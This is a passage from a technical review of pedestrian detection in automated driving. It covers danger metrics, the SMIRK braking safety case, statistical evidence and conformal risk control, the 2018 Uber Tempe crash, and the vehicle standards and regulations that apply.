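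It also needs far more people than the 159 in the critical zone. If a tenth of those 159 were children, one extra miss would lower recall for children by about 6 points.

### When the danger estimate is wrong

All these methods could give too little weight to the person the car is about to hit. In *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) tested common danger measures on simulated accidents, using the true positions and speeds. With a time-to-collision limit of 3 seconds, the object that the car later hit was flagged in only 32% of frames.

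That figure makes the measure look worse than it is, because many of the frames come from well before the accident, when a 3-second limit should not yet apply. The measure flagged the object at least once in 97.7% of accidents, on average 2.3 seconds before the collision. In the worst case, however, the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. (The paper lists 159 accidents, but its percentages fit a total of 86 much better.)

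The results for pedestrians are worse. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested how well different measures identify critical pedestrians. Precision is the share of flagged pedestrians who are critical, and recall is the share of critical pedestrians whom the measure flags.

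| Measure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 99% | 3% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (rules for safe distances) | 61% | 28% |
| Time to accident | 9% | 97% |
| New measure for pedestrians | 96% | 45% |

Ordinary time to collision misses nearly all critical pedestrians, while time to accident flags almost everyone. The new measure allows for pedestrians changing direction and always flags those on the road near the car, but it still misses more than half of the critical ones. It also assumes that pedestrians move at 2.8 m/s, which is a fast walk for an adult, but a running child can be faster.

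These percentages depend on a debatable definition of who is critical, because no standard one exists. The labels come partly from existing danger measures and partly from a calculation of where each person could go. That calculation resembles the new measure, so the labels probably favour it. Gamerdinger and colleagues also trained a classifier that reached a precision of 93% and a recall of 94% across all types of road user. But it learned from the same kind of labels, and they chose its decision threshold on the test data, so the result is weak evidence of how well it detects real danger.

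One remedy is to treat an object as critical if any of several measures flags it. In the 2025 study, adding a braking-distance rule to time to collision raised the share of frames with the correct flag from 35% to 64%. Gamerdinger and colleagues also suggest calculating danger from the other road user's point of view as well as the car's, which doubled the share for the safe-distance rules to 38%. However, they looked only at objects that the car went on to hit, so a rule that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how many harmless objects the combined measures would flag.

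Training and testing can also use recorded positions and speeds, as Lyssenko and colleagues did, so that the danger score does not depend on what the car's own software detects. Where this data is missing, *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) uses the apparent movement between successive images to help find dangerous failures to detect pedestrians.

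The harm done by a wrong danger estimate depends on how engineers use it. In the safety-adapted loss, a pedestrian with a danger score of zero still counts as much as in ordinary training, but in a weighted IoU, a weight close to zero removes almost all of the errors on that pedestrian from the score. It is therefore safer to use danger only to increase a pedestrian's weight, and to report the unweighted recall as well.

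## A worked safety case: the SMIRK pedestrian braking system

A network that finds more pedestrians than its predecessor may still not be safe enough to use. Developers argue that a system is safe enough by writing a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Complete public examples are rare, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system built by Swedish researchers and companies.

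SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and it draws boxes around pedestrians instead of labelling pixels. Its results therefore don't measure how well segmentation works, but a segmentation team can copy the steps from hazard to requirement to test. The results also show why test results need to be broken down by group. SMIRK met its limit on missed pedestrians overall, but the published counts imply that it exceeded the limit for one of its three test pedestrians, a construction worker.

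### From hazard to requirement

SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

1. A radar looks for any object that the car would hit within 4 seconds if both kept moving as they are.
2. A detector based on YOLOv5, a widely used network, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. An anomaly filter compresses the picture inside the box and reconstructs it. It can reconstruct familiar things well, so it rejects the object if the reconstruction is poor.
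4. After a final plausibility check, the car brakes at full power.

The safety case covers a deliberately narrow operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, which divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. They began with two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake when nobody is there, which could be fatal too, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

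They derived one requirement for the whole system from these hazards: it must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To meet it, the learned component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives a warning and reject objects unlike the training data. They set numerical limits so that both of these requirements could be tested. The table compares the main limits with the results on the final test images.

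| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position, and its largest error was 12.8 cm.

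Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row of the table shows that it failed one. The requirement as they wrote it allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image runs, and SMIRK had them in 2.3%. Their results table counts this as a pass because it uses a limit of 3%.

The origin of the 93% figure is also a weakness. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in AMLAS and checked that it worked in their simulations. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions, although AMLAS expects developers to start from an acceptable level of risk.

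### Which pedestrians SMIRK missed

The simulator had eight human figures and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes. Each figure moved through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and starting distances. Borg and colleagues never used the same figure for both training and testing. They trained the detector on three adult figures in casual or business clothes, and the final test used a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran this test on 208,884 images, 97% of which showed a pedestrian.

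The filter did what it was meant to do for false detections. Within 80 metres, it cut them from 330 to 23 and rejected every basic shape. The remaining 23 were poorly fitting boxes around real pedestrians. But it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. These are the misses at all distances, out of about 69,300 images per figure:

| Figure | Missed by detector alone | Missed with filter |
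|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues identify children as the most problematic group but show that SMIRK still met its limits for them. More than 90% of the missed children were over 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover.

The construction worker is the more serious problem. The filter added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and the worker accounts for 2,546 of them. He appears in roughly 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed him in about 9% of them, above the limit of 7%. The average miss rate across all three figures was only 3.2% because SMIRK rarely missed the other two.

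Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, so the filter probably treated his appearance as an anomaly. SMIRK never reverses a rejection during an encounter, so one wrong decision can stop it from braking for that person at all.

People at the edge of the picture were another weak point. With the filter, SMIRK missed 22% of those whose box touched the edge.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely reduced the speed before impact. In the other, the speed fell from 11 to 3.1 m/s. Perfect detection would not have prevented either collision, so a safety case also needs tests of the complete system. SMIRK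 did not brake for any of the basic shapes.

### The limits of the SMIRK case

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that little of this carries over to a real road. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the system was exposed to very few of the things a real camera might mistake for a person. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The anomaly filter was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off within 10 metres. They did not systematically analyse how the safety argument would change for a physical car, and RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, which hosts the software, warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

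### The same steps for a segmentation network

A safety case for class emphasis must first justify putting pedestrians ahead of other classes. The SMIRK team set its detector's confidence threshold to meet the limit on false detections rather than the limit on misses. That makes some sense when a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot undo an unnecessary emergency stop. A driverless car has nobody to correct a miss, so the case for accepting more false alarms is stronger. The priority must therefore be based on an analysis of the particular car, including its other sensors and who, if anyone, can take over.

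The next step is to set a minimum accuracy for every class that matters to safety. Hawkins and colleagues describe a developer with five models that all meet the minimum accuracy for each of ten classes, though each model is best at a different class. Choosing among them involves a trade-off, and the best choice may differ between town and countryside. Class emphasis can guide the choice among acceptable models, but it can't justify accepting a model that falls below the minimum for vehicles.

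A set of requirements might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Hazard | Requirement on the network |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | Find 99.9% of people in or entering the car's path while there is still time to stop |
| Hitting a motorcyclist | Find 99.9%, with a separate score from cars and cyclists |
| Hitting a vehicle | Find 99.9% of vehicles in the path, including stationary ones |
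| Braking for nobody | Report at most one false pedestrian in the path per 1,000 km |

Motorcycles need their own row because an average can hide them, as when Yang's Waymo entry improved mIoU while labelling no motorcyclists correctly.

The table counts people and vehicles instead of pixels, so the developer must define when a patch of pixels counts as a detection. The definition should match what the planning software needs in order to brake.

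A cap on false pedestrians should be set per unit of distance or driving time. SMIRK's limit is 0.1% per image. A camera taking 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a network that labels all of them could report 36 false pedestrians an hour and still comply. SMIRK would report far fewer because it checks the camera only after a radar warning. The developer of a segmentation network without a radar trigger should count false pedestrian patches that lie in the car's path and last long enough to cause braking.

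Every change to the class weights or the cost matrix requires repeating all these tests, even for classes the developer did not mean to affect, because gains for one class often came with losses for another in the earlier experiments. Adding a new anomaly filter also requires repeating them, as the construction worker case shows.

AMLAS also requires developers to keep the final verification data away from the people who build the model. If a team adjusts the weights, checks the verification score and adjusts them again, it gradually fits the model to the verification images and needs a fresh set for the final claim.

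### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose the system misses a share p of all pedestrians, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A claim that the system misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians therefore needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, or about 4,700 if there is one miss.

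A developer should plan for more than the minimum. A system with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

The calculation applies separately to each group and condition the claim covers. A set of 3,000 daylight encounters does not support a claim about rainy nights, and a set of 3,000 encounters that includes only 100 children can at best support a claim that the miss rate for children is no higher than about 3%.

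Treating video frames as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. SMIRK's final test contains 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they come from only 1,848 scenarios, or about 110 images each. A detector that misses someone in one frame will often miss the same person a tenth of a second later. If there had been no misses, counting images would have given an upper bound of 0.0015% on the miss rate, while counting scenarios would have given 0.16%.

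Even the scenarios are not independent for every purpose, because they involve only three human figures. The sample size is therefore 3 when testing whether SMIRK recognises people who look different from its training data. If it recognised all three, it could still fail to recognise up to 63% of such people.

The encounters must also be a random sample of those the car will meet. Borg and colleagues chose SMIRK's 25 system tests to cover every pair of test conditions, such as a running pedestrian and a fast car, which is a good way to look for faults but doesn't produce a random sample. Even if it had, braking in all 25 tests would only show that the failure rate is probably below about 11%.

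### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

The 3/n rule checks a finished system. A related method, conformal risk control, uses held-out images to choose the threshold for the pedestrian label so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for any network that gives each pixel a score.

For pedestrians, the software could apply the label wherever the pedestrian probability is at least 1 − λ. Raising λ lowers the threshold and labels more pixels. The loss for an image is the share of its pedestrian pixels that the software misses. With n held-out images that contain pedestrians, the method picks

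λ̂ = the smallest λ for which [n/(n + 1)] R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

R(λ) is the average loss on the held-out images, α is the target, and B is the largest possible loss, 1, which occurs when the software misses every pedestrian pixel. With 500 images and a target of 1%, the threshold must keep the average loss to 0.80% or less. The gap between 0.80% and 1% allows for the uncertainty of estimating the loss from only 500 images.

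The proof treats the next image as part of the held-out set and assumes it has the maximum loss, B. If the average loss over all n + 1 images still meets the target, and the new image is equally likely to be any one of them, then its expected loss also meets the target.

Unlike the cost-based thresholds described earlier, this method doesn't need accurate probabilities. If they are inaccurate, the guarantee still holds, but the software has to label a larger area as pedestrian. The threshold is also based on a target miss rate, not on a judgement of how much harm each mistake does, so someone still has to justify the target.

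The guarantee is weaker than the 95% confidence bound because the method controls only the average miss rate over many possible held-out sets. A particular set can give a threshold that misses more than the target. This is why a target of 0.1% needs only 999 held-out images with no misses, a third of the 3,000 encounters in the earlier calculation. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps, growths in the gut, with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

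The central assumption is that future images resemble the held-out ones. More precisely, the old and new images must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Images from dry days therefore give no guarantee for rainy nights, and neighbouring frames from a few drives give only a weak guarantee for a new street.

### An average target can hide a bad group

Even when the assumption holds, the miss rate can be much higher for some kinds of image. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) identifies this weakness in segmentation, and Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026) measured it on Cityscapes in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*. They sorted images into three groups by how much road they show, reasoning that images with less road contain more objects that matter. With a target of 10%, they set the thresholds on 400 images and tested them on 100, repeating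 this with 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Average miss rate | Worst group | Labelled area / true area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 9.6% | 18.7% | 2.9 |
| A threshold for each group | 8.9% | 10.2% | 50.8 |
| One threshold, weighted groups | 4.3% | 10.1% | 6.8 |

A single threshold meets the target on average but misses nearly twice as much in the worst group. Separate thresholds for each group fix this, but small groups have so few images that their thresholds become extremely conservative, and the labelled areas are about 50 times too large. A pedestrian label that oversized could cover most of the street.

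The weighted method multiplies each image's loss by the importance of its group divided by the group's frequency. This protects rare groups with a smaller trade-off, but it controls only a weighted average, so a single group can still exceed the target. It also needs more data. In a second experiment with polyps, one group made up 5% of the images and had 65% of the importance, so its losses were multiplied by 13 and B rose to about 13. With 400 held-out images, B/(n + 1) alone uses up 3.2 points of the 10-point target.

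These results do not show how many pedestrians the software would miss. The loss pools the pixels of all classes, and pedestrians fill so few pixels that the software could miss nearly every pedestrian and still meet a 10% target. A safety case would need a loss for pedestrians alone, preferably one that counts people instead of pixels.

### Capping false pedestrians as well

The basic method requires a loss that can only fall as λ rises. Missed pedestrians meet this condition, but false pedestrians increase as λ rises, and a combined score may fall and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail badly for losses that can rise with λ. Their simplest repair replaces the loss at each λ with the worst loss at that λ or any higher one. This helps little with false pedestrians, because the worst case is an image labelled entirely as pedestrian.

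*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a steadily falling loss matters because it makes the choice of threshold stable, and that this stability is enough for the guarantee. Other stable methods can therefore control losses that don't fall steadily.

A developer can also handle the two limits in turn. Conformal risk control picks the highest probability threshold that meets the target for misses, which also gives the fewest false pedestrians of any threshold that meets it. The developer then measures the false pedestrians on separate images. If they exceed the cap, changing the threshold cannot satisfy both limits, and the developer has to improve the network.

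### Limiting the damage from an update

The same mathematics can help when a developer retrains a network. In *RALC*, Yin (2026) took networks trained on Cityscapes, trained them further on images of bad weather and darkness, and tested them on BDD100K. With SegFormer-B0, the further training raised mIoU in difficult conditions by 5.1 points. But it also added an average of 10,769 wrong pixels to each ordinary daytime image, about 1.2% of its pixels, counting images with no net increase as zero.

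RALC compares the old and new labels for each image and accepts only some of the changes, starting with those where the new network's confidence exceeds the old one's by the most. One changed pixel can add at most one error, so the number of changes gives a worst case for the new image. The software accepts the largest set of changes for which

added errors on the n held-out images + changes in the new image ≤ (n + 1) × permitted errors per image

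Yin permitted about 9,700 added errors per image, and the full update exceeded that limit. With only ten held-out daytime images, RALC kept 2.8 of the 5.1 points and added about 3,000 errors per image. The guarantee covers only ordinary daytime images, and the developer must freeze both networks before using the held-out images. Changing the weights again therefore requires a new calibration.

RALC treats every wrong pixel alike, so 3,000 added errors could be harmless patches of sky or an entire pedestrian. A version that prioritises pedestrians could separately limit changes that remove the pedestrian label. Each such change can lose at most one pedestrian pixel, so the same argument would limit the average number of pedestrian pixels an update loses.

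## What standards and vehicle rules require, read against the 2018 Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never labelled her as a pedestrian. A correct and steady label would probably have helped. But the software also discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her label, and it delayed braking because Uber worried about false alarms.

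Most standards and rules for automated cars let the manufacturer decide what miss rate for pedestrians is acceptable. The US rule on automatic emergency braking is the most concrete, since it requires a car to stop without touching a mannequin. Its tests for needless braking are much less thorough.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting.

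Its software combined data from a laser scanner, radars and cameras, and labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to follow its lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
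| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software relabelled the woman, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object, although she was walking steadily across the road. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

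Uber's design did not properly account for people crossing outside crosswalks. The software did not assign pedestrians there the goal of crossing the road, though it could still predict a crossing from someone's speed if it labelled them as a pedestrian continuously. Uber knew that such crossings happened. It trained its operators to expect them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

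The NTSB does not fully explain why the software mislabelled the pedestrian. One passage attributes the errors to the absence of a crosswalk, while another says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them a goal. The investigators did not trace the errors to the weighting of classes in training.

### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its design defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when this delay began.

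After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The one-second delay was only part of the problem, because the system also limited how quickly braking could increase. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. With a limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Even if the car had started braking at once, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

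To stop in time under the original limits, the car had to start braking a little over 2 seconds before impact. At that point the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had an estimated 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

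Uber's practices had made such inattention more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operators, and Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The investigators listed these weaknesses as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's poor oversight.

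The Volvo also had its own warning and emergency-braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

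### What higher pedestrian recall would have changed

Recall for this pedestrian was zero because the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. If it had done so 4 or 5 seconds before impact and kept that label, it could have used her speed to predict that she would cross. The car would then have had time to stop.

But higher recall does not guarantee a steady label. If a better network had labelled her as a pedestrian in every second frame and as a bicycle in the others, its recall would have been 50% instead of zero. Each change of label would still have erased her history, so the predicted path might have been no better. Requirements for such software should therefore limit changes of label during an encounter as well as the share of frames with a wrong label. SMIRK's limit on repeated misses within five images partly does this.

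The software could also have predicted the crossing without recognising her as a pedestrian. Her positions over several seconds showed something moving sideways towards the car's lane. If the software had kept those positions when the label changed, the exact label would have mattered less.

Better segmentation of the camera images might not have detected the pedestrian in time. In the recording from the self-driving system's forward camera, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. If the live images were no clearer, a camera network with perfect pedestrian recall would have detected her at about the last moment the car could still stop under its original limits. The radar and laser scanner had detected her more than 3 seconds earlier.

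Uber tested a later version of its software in a simulation of the crash. The software labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before that time and avoided her. However, Uber had by then changed how the software combined sensor data, kept tracking histories and predicted crossings, so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from correct labelling.

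Higher recall can also bring more false alarms, and Uber introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. An engineer who makes the network more sensitive to pedestrians may therefore feel obliged to make the software more cautious about braking, which would undo some of the benefit. Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

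### Three ISO standards for three kinds of failure

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standards for car electronics and software. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. None of the three most relevant standards sets a minimum recall, precision or IoU for pedestrians.

**ISO 26262** deals with faults, such as a broken sensor, a failed processor or a programming error. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. The ratings determine how strict the development process must be, on a scale from A to D. At level D, the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour).

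That figure applies to hardware and sets no limit on how often a working network may overlook someone. A car could meet it and still mislabel every person pushing a bicycle. In Tempe, the car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

**ISO 21448** covers harm that occurs when a system works as built but its design is not good enough. It fits the Tempe crash much better. The system could not assign a goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, which was a gap in the specification. Its changing labels were a performance limit. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which could include an operator who stops watching the road because the car usually drives well.

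Developers following ISO 21448 look for conditions that trigger such weaknesses, like a person pushing a bicycle at night. They then try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous situations. They must set criteria for acceptable remaining risk and show that the system meets them, but the standard does not specify numerical limits. ISO 21448 became a full standard in 2022, four years after the crash.

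**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. (A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement to issue than a full ISO standard.) Developers have to derive the AI component's requirements from the car's safety requirements, justify their choice of data and support their claims with evidence.

A decision to favour pedestrians would belong in that argument. Like AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 provides a structure for justifying the decision but no numerical threshold for judging whether the result is good enough.

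### UN and EU rules for automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, but they are not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. It takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of those countries object. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, the draft covers cars, buses and lorries.

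Manufacturers will need a safety case and a company-wide system for managing safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A companion proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also calls for simulation, track and road tests, and for monitoring after the cars go on sale. Under this approach, the manufacturer sets any limit on missed pedestrians in its safety case, and the authorities have to judge whether that limit is strict enough.

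The company-wide requirement matters as much as the tests. Even with a network that had excellent pedestrian recall, Uber's self-driving division could still have lacked anyone whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing it on public roads.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires the driving system to detect and respond to other road users, and to consider their vulnerability when avoiding a collision. It also forbids prioritising the lives of people inside the car over those outside, which would be hard to reconcile with the "egoistic" cost matrix of 2019.

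The regulation gives no recall figure for pedestrians, but it does suggest an overall safety level of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. A developer can turn this into a limit on missed pedestrians:

permitted miss rate = permitted deaths per hour / (encounters per hour × chance that a miss is fatal)

Suppose that a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 10 hours and that one miss in ten is fatal. If missed pedestrians were the only cause of death, the permitted miss rate would be

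10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵

The car could therefore miss one pedestrian in 100,000. The real limit would have to be lower, because other kinds of crash count towards the same allowance. The limit applies to the whole car over a whole encounter, so a car whose network misses a pedestrian in one frame in a thousand might still comply if the misses are brief.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. In a city centre with ten such encounters an hour, the same calculation gives a limit of one miss in 10 million. A developer who quotes a miss rate from this kind of calculation should state how many encounters it assumes and where that number comes from.

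### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's principles for judging automated cars to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The consultation document *Automated Vehicles* explains that a car passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally".

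The detailed principles are still in draft. The government published ten of them on 17 June 2026 and invited comments until 9 September (Bourne, 2026, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) lists "hazard anticipation, perception and reaction" as one of the topics.

The Tempe crash shows why perception and anticipation need to be considered together. A careful driver who saw a figure pushing something across the road would slow down before deciding whether it was a pedestrian or a bicycle. The "careful and competent driver" standard therefore applies to the car's behaviour and leaves the network's accuracy for each class to the developer. The standard is also hard to quantify, because nobody has measured how often such a driver mistakes one class for another.

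The Act's rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). On its page about the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, the government says it plans to implement the full Act in 2027.

### The US braking rule

The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, applies to new cars and light trucks, including those driven by people. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the final rule in 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. In it, NHTSA reported that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, and it expected the rule to save at least 362 lives a year, counting both pedestrians and people in vehicles.

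eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to warn the driver and brake by itself for a pedestrian at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. In the tests, the car must not touch the mannequin. The tests use adult and child mannequins and take place in daylight and near-total darkness, with low beams and high beams.

*FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists tests in which the mannequin crosses from either side, stands in the car's path or walks along it. In one test, the car's view of the mannequin is obstructed. Amendments in the Federal Register (2024) corrected an error in that test.

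These tests measure the whole chain from sensor to brake. A car can pass even if it labels the mannequin as a bicycle, as long as it stops, and can fail with a perfect segmentation map if it brakes too late. The tests would have been a useful check on a car like Uber's, whose speed of 71 km/h in Tempe was just inside the required range.

However, the tests take place on a dry track, without the rain and fog in which the IDD-AW network did worst at labelling people. The adult and child mannequins also do not represent someone pushing a bicycle. As with SMIRK's 25 simulated encounters, a small number of successful runs provides little evidence about rare failures.

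The rule generally forbids a switch that turns the braking system off, but it lets manufacturers deactivate the system when another vehicle system would interfere with it. Uber and Volvo gave interference as a reason for switching off the Volvo's braking system, so a future manufacturer might try to use this exception.

The false-activation requirement is looser than the pedestrian requirement. In two test situations, the car must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more. In the first, it drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the second, it passes between two vehicles outside its path. Both are sensible checks for false radar or camera warnings, but neither includes anything that looks like a person, so a network that mistakes shadows, posters or bollards for pedestrians could pass both.

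This imbalance could encourage class emphasis. A manufacturer whose car struggles to avoid the mannequin in the dark can lower the threshold for detecting pedestrians, and the two false-activation tests may not reveal the resulting unnecessary braking. The manufacturer would still face complaints from drivers and, if the braking is dangerous, scrutiny from NHTSA's defect investigators.

The rule's compliance date is 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a regulatory freeze had made carmakers unsure of that date by April 2026. On 24 November, NHTSA proposed moving it to 2031. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, although NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change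 sound settled.

The agency said that cars from model year 2025 still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024 it had argued that the requirements were practicable, partly because many cars from 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided the mannequin in its tests. A road-safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the proposal an "unnecessary delay" that endangers road users.

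FMVSS 127 does not test whether a car can drive itself. NHTSA plans to seek comments on how to assess that, so a US performance standard for driverless systems is still some way off.

### How much harm does needless braking do?

There is evidence of harm from unnecessary braking, but it is too patchy to estimate a rate. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason. Six described crashes with minor injuries. That month it also began investigating about 416,000 Teslas after 354 similar complaints, though it knew of no crashes or injuries among them at the time.

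Complaints are a poor basis for an estimate. Many drivers never report a false alarm, and some who do may have overlooked a real hazard. The counts also don't include kilometres driven or separate false pedestrian detections from other causes, such as bridges or oncoming lorries. The complaints do confirm that needless braking can injure people, which is reason enough to limit it.

Uber's crash record has similar limits. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. Frequent unexpected braking could explain this pattern, but human drivers also run into cars that have stopped for good reasons, and the NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

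The Tempe crash shows that false alarms can also cause harm indirectly, in a way that crash counts would miss. No false alarm occurred that night, but Uber had delayed emergency braking because it feared false alarms. A safety case should therefore list every delay or filter that engineers have added to suppress false alarms, and test how each one affects braking for real pedestrians.

In its November 2026 proposal, NHTSA asks carmakers and the public for better data on false braking and the safety risks of braking unexpectedly.
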